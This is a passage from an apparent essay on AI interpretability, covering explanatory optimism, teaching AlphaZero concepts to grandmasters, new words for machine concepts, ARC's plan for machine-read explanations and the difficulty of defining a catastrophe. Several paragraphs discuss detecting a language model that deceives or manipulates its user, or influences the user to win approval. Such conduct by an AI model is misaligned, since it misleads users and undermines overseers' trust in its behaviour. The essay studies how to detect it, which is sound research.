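The idea is modeled on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, so a slow one can compute everything a fast one can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that explanation may work similarly, so that a mind able to understand explanations in general could understand any other such mind.

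However, they offer no arguments that the principle is true. They present it as an assumption that the field already depends on, and they leave others to define the complexity classes. If even the weak form is false, they think researchers who want to explain networks to people should reconsider their plans.

Even if the weak form were true, it wouldn't answer the argument about omitted detail. If a model makes a million decisions a day and people understand 99.9 percent of them, nobody understands the other thousand, and a rare harmful behavior could be among them. The strong form would answer the argument in principle, but it sets no limit on how long understanding might take.

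### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers some evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine that plays better than they do. AlphaZero learned without human games, so its concepts needn't match those of human players. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

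A concept in this study is a direction in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, the researchers compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse sequence it had considered. If z₊ is a list of activations from the preferred sequence and z₋ is the matching list from the worse one, they looked for a direction v such that

v · z₊ ≥ v · z₋

for all the pairs, with as few nonzero entries in v as possible. Such a direction represents something that is more strongly present when AlphaZero is following the better plan.

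Two filters removed most of the unsuitable candidate concepts. One compared AlphaZero's games with human games, to exclude concepts already present in human play. For the other, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They excluded concepts that the weaker version couldn't learn this way, because they didn't expect people to learn them from examples either.

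The four grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They had to work out each concept from the moves, because nobody had given them a name or a verbal definition for it.

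This shows that people can learn at least some knowledge that seems new to them. But the study had only four participants and compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice or easier positions could account for part of the improvement. The second filter also selected concepts that were easy to teach. The result therefore doesn't indicate how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, which is what the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is about.

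A person can also learn to use a concept without understanding how the network computes it. A grandmaster who finds AlphaZero's move may have reached it by different reasoning. This hardly matters in chess, because the grandmaster can check the move against AlphaZero's. But if a language model had an unfamiliar concept that helped it decide when to deceive people, nobody would have a reliable set of answers to practice on.

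### New words for machine concepts

Once people have learned an unfamiliar concept, they need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should share new words, some for machine concepts that people need to learn and others for human concepts they want to teach machines. A useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

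Their demonstration adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary as a token. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model receives when the token appears. The researchers trained only the new token's embedding and left the model's other weights unchanged, so the model had to connect the word to something it could already represent. When used in a request, one new word made the model write longer answers, and another made its answers more varied.

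People already understood length and variety, so the experiment shows that a new word can convey a human concept to a machine, but not that a word can convey a machine's concept to people. To understand such a word, someone would have to learn when it applies, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a later paper in the same series, by Ayonrinde, proposes ways to teach machine concepts to people.

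The number of concepts is another difficulty. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Someone who learned ten new words a day would need more than 8,000 years to learn a name for each. If only one feature in 10,000 mattered for safety and lacked a familiar name, the list would shrink to 3,000 words, which a person could learn in less than a year. But someone would first have to identify those 3,000 features. New words may therefore help people discuss concepts they have already found, but they don't help much with finding hidden ones.

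### The argument that people need not

The case for explanations that only a program can use also has four steps.

1. The purpose of an explanation is to answer questions about a model, such as how often it will cause a catastrophe.
2. A program can answer such questions from an explanation that no person understands.
3. Requiring that people understand the explanation makes it harder to find.
4. Researchers who need only the answer should therefore drop the requirement.

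In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano argues for the third step. Interpretability researchers often want explanations that are short or that people can understand, which he considers "likely to be a significantly higher bar" than finding any explanation at all.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or weights. Suppose an explanation of one of its behaviors, such as its tendency to associate the words "happy" and "smile", also took 175 billion numbers. A person reading one number per second without stopping would need about 5,500 years to finish it. But a computer found GPT-3's weights by searching among possible settings, so a computer might be able to find an explanation of that size in a similar way.

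Christiano makes this more precise by first considering random search. If training tried random sets of weights until one worked, a random search for an explanation no larger than the model should take no longer than training did. If training instead improved the model in small steps, each step would have to require only a small change to the explanation. Christiano thinks that if this works, it could plausibly be extended to gradient descent.

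Explanations aren't always smaller than what they explain, though. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the game may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits to describe than the rules. Christiano answers that such a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often, so a program that searches random grids for as long as the game runs should find it too. He found no clear counterexample to the general claim but had no proof of it.

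The third step needs a qualification, because although ARC's explanations don't have to make sense to a person, they have to be formal enough for a program to use. Christiano acknowledges that an explanation that seems right to people might not meet this standard, which would make ARC's goal harder in some respects than the usual one. For example, a person can learn something from the statement that a neuron detects open brackets, but an estimator also needs information about how often and how strongly the neuron responds, and how its errors affect later layers.

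ARC's approach still requires the main work of interpretability. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what a camera will show and has a single neuron for whether a person is really there. That neuron would distinguish a real face from a picture that someone put in front of the camera. Finding the neuron is the hard part of the explanation, whether a person or a machine reads it afterward. Christiano expects real models to represent such things in more complicated ways, but thinks that obstacles to ARC's search would probably also affect other kinds of interpretability.

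The first step is also incomplete, because people sometimes use explanations to find questions they hadn't thought to ask. Anthropic's researchers learned about mismatched languages in their training data after reading descriptions that unexpectedly mentioned Russian. A program that estimates the probability of a named catastrophe would not have reported this. Steinhardt's plan for interpretability assistants keeps some of this benefit by letting people question a system that understands more than they do, but they still have to think of the questions.

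People may not need to understand an explanation when they have a precise question and a program they can trust to answer it. Christiano's two bets are that good explanations exist and that a search can find them. Even if ARC is right about both, people will still have to supply the question.

### What people must still understand

An estimate of how often a model causes a catastrophe depends on the estimator, the inputs it assumes and the definition of a catastrophe. People have to understand all three well enough to know what the estimate means.

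People don't have to follow the estimator's calculations, but they need a reason to believe it hasn't missed something important. ARC's overview of its research, written by one researcher who doesn't speak for the whole organization, suggests what that reason could be. Checking neurons one at a time can't rule out deception, because a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone and deception depends on how the neurons interact. The estimator has to divide the calculation into simple parts that are unrelated to one another, so that they can't combine to produce something the separate checks missed. Whoever relies on the result has to understand why the parts are unrelated.

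The assumed inputs can matter just as much. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of request, and someone estimating its failure rate assumes that such requests make up one in a billion. The estimate will be one failure in a billion, which is correct for the assumed inputs. If these requests actually make up one in a thousand, the true rate will be a million times higher. An agent's actions also affect what inputs it encounters next, so recording what people ask it today isn't enough to determine the distribution.

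A related limit, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is that most interpretability research explains a model, but what acts in the world is a larger system. The system may add tools, a method for choosing among several answers, or other models. A group of agents, like a market, can behave in ways that are hard to predict from any one of them. An estimate for a single model would then cover only part of what people are worried about.

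### The objection about specification

The definition of a catastrophe is the hardest of the three to supply. A commenter on Christiano's 2026 account of ARC's plans objects that the necessary information may not be in the model. Whether an action is aligned with what people want depends on what they asked for, why they asked, what they misunderstood and who else the action affects. The same behavior can be helpful in one setting and harmful in another, and no analysis of the weights can settle which, because some of the relevant facts are outside the model.

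The commenter compares this to judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted. Knowing the instruction and what the employee did isn't enough, because the manager may have been mistaken, circumstances may have changed, or the employee may have had time to ask for clarification. People judge such cases all the time, but nobody has a general formula for them.

The objection goes beyond the difficulty of writing good rules. Any useful explanation keeps some differences inside the model and ignores others, so someone has to decide which ones matter. Two internal states might lead to the same words but differ in whether the model was trying to mislead the user. An explanation meant to detect manipulation has to distinguish these states, even though one that only has to predict the words doesn't. A complete account of the computation would include both states, but it wouldn't explain why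 the difference matters.

The commenter accepts that formal methods could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system opened files it had no permission to read or took an irreversible action without confirmation. But defining these properties exactly requires leaving out much of the context, which is often what people care about.

Someone defending ARC could reply that it doesn't need a complete definition of good behavior to estimate the probability of a few extreme outcomes. People disagree about what makes an answer helpful, but hardly anyone thinks a model should help someone release a deadly virus. The objection applies much more strongly to ARC's larger hope of training a model to be aligned, because that requires some measure of how good the model's actions are.

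ARC's overview lists this measure as one of the plan's requirements. It would be a mathematical function that takes the model's outputs, or perhaps the resulting state of the world, and returns a score. The function could be far too slow to use in practice, but it would have to be well defined. The author says ARC has recently spent very little time on this, considers it the most neglected part of the plan, and expects that ARC won't be able to test any solution for years.

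In the approach he finds most plausible, the AI system would help its user stay safe and learn about the world, guided by the user's current preferences. It would leave hard questions to the user's future self, who might know the answers by then. But the system must not influence that future self just to get approval. ARC would have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better, and he regards this as a technical problem that ARC's tools would have to address.

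That approach still requires a choice of values, though it leaves the choice partly to the user. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, separates the technical question of how to encode values in an AI system from the normative question of what those values should be. An estimator could help with the first question by measuring how well a model follows a given standard, but people would still have to agree on the standard.

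The specification problem also affects explanations written for people. Someone who understood every circuit in a model would still have to judge which behavior was acceptable. But a person can judge a particular case without a written general rule, while a program needs the rule in advance. This is a reason to keep people involved even if they can't understand the whole model. They could examine unusual cases that a program finds and use them to correct the definition of acceptable behavior.

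### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematicians recently accepted an argument that was too long for anyone to have read. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a version with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The first explanation a machine finds may therefore be much longer than necessary.

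People could know that the proof was correct without understanding it, but they had to understand what it proved. The hypothesis is that, apart from a well-known set of exceptions, every input at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. Mathematicians had agreed on how to state this long before anyone proved it. They could compare that statement with the version written in Lean, and they had good reasons to trust the checker.

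An explanation of a neural network could be just as long and just as useful to people who never read it. But ARC's estimators don't offer the certainty of a proof, so people would need other reasons to trust the result. There is also no agreed formal definition of a safe model, so two teams could define a catastrophe differently, analyze the same model without error, and disagree about whether anyone should use it.
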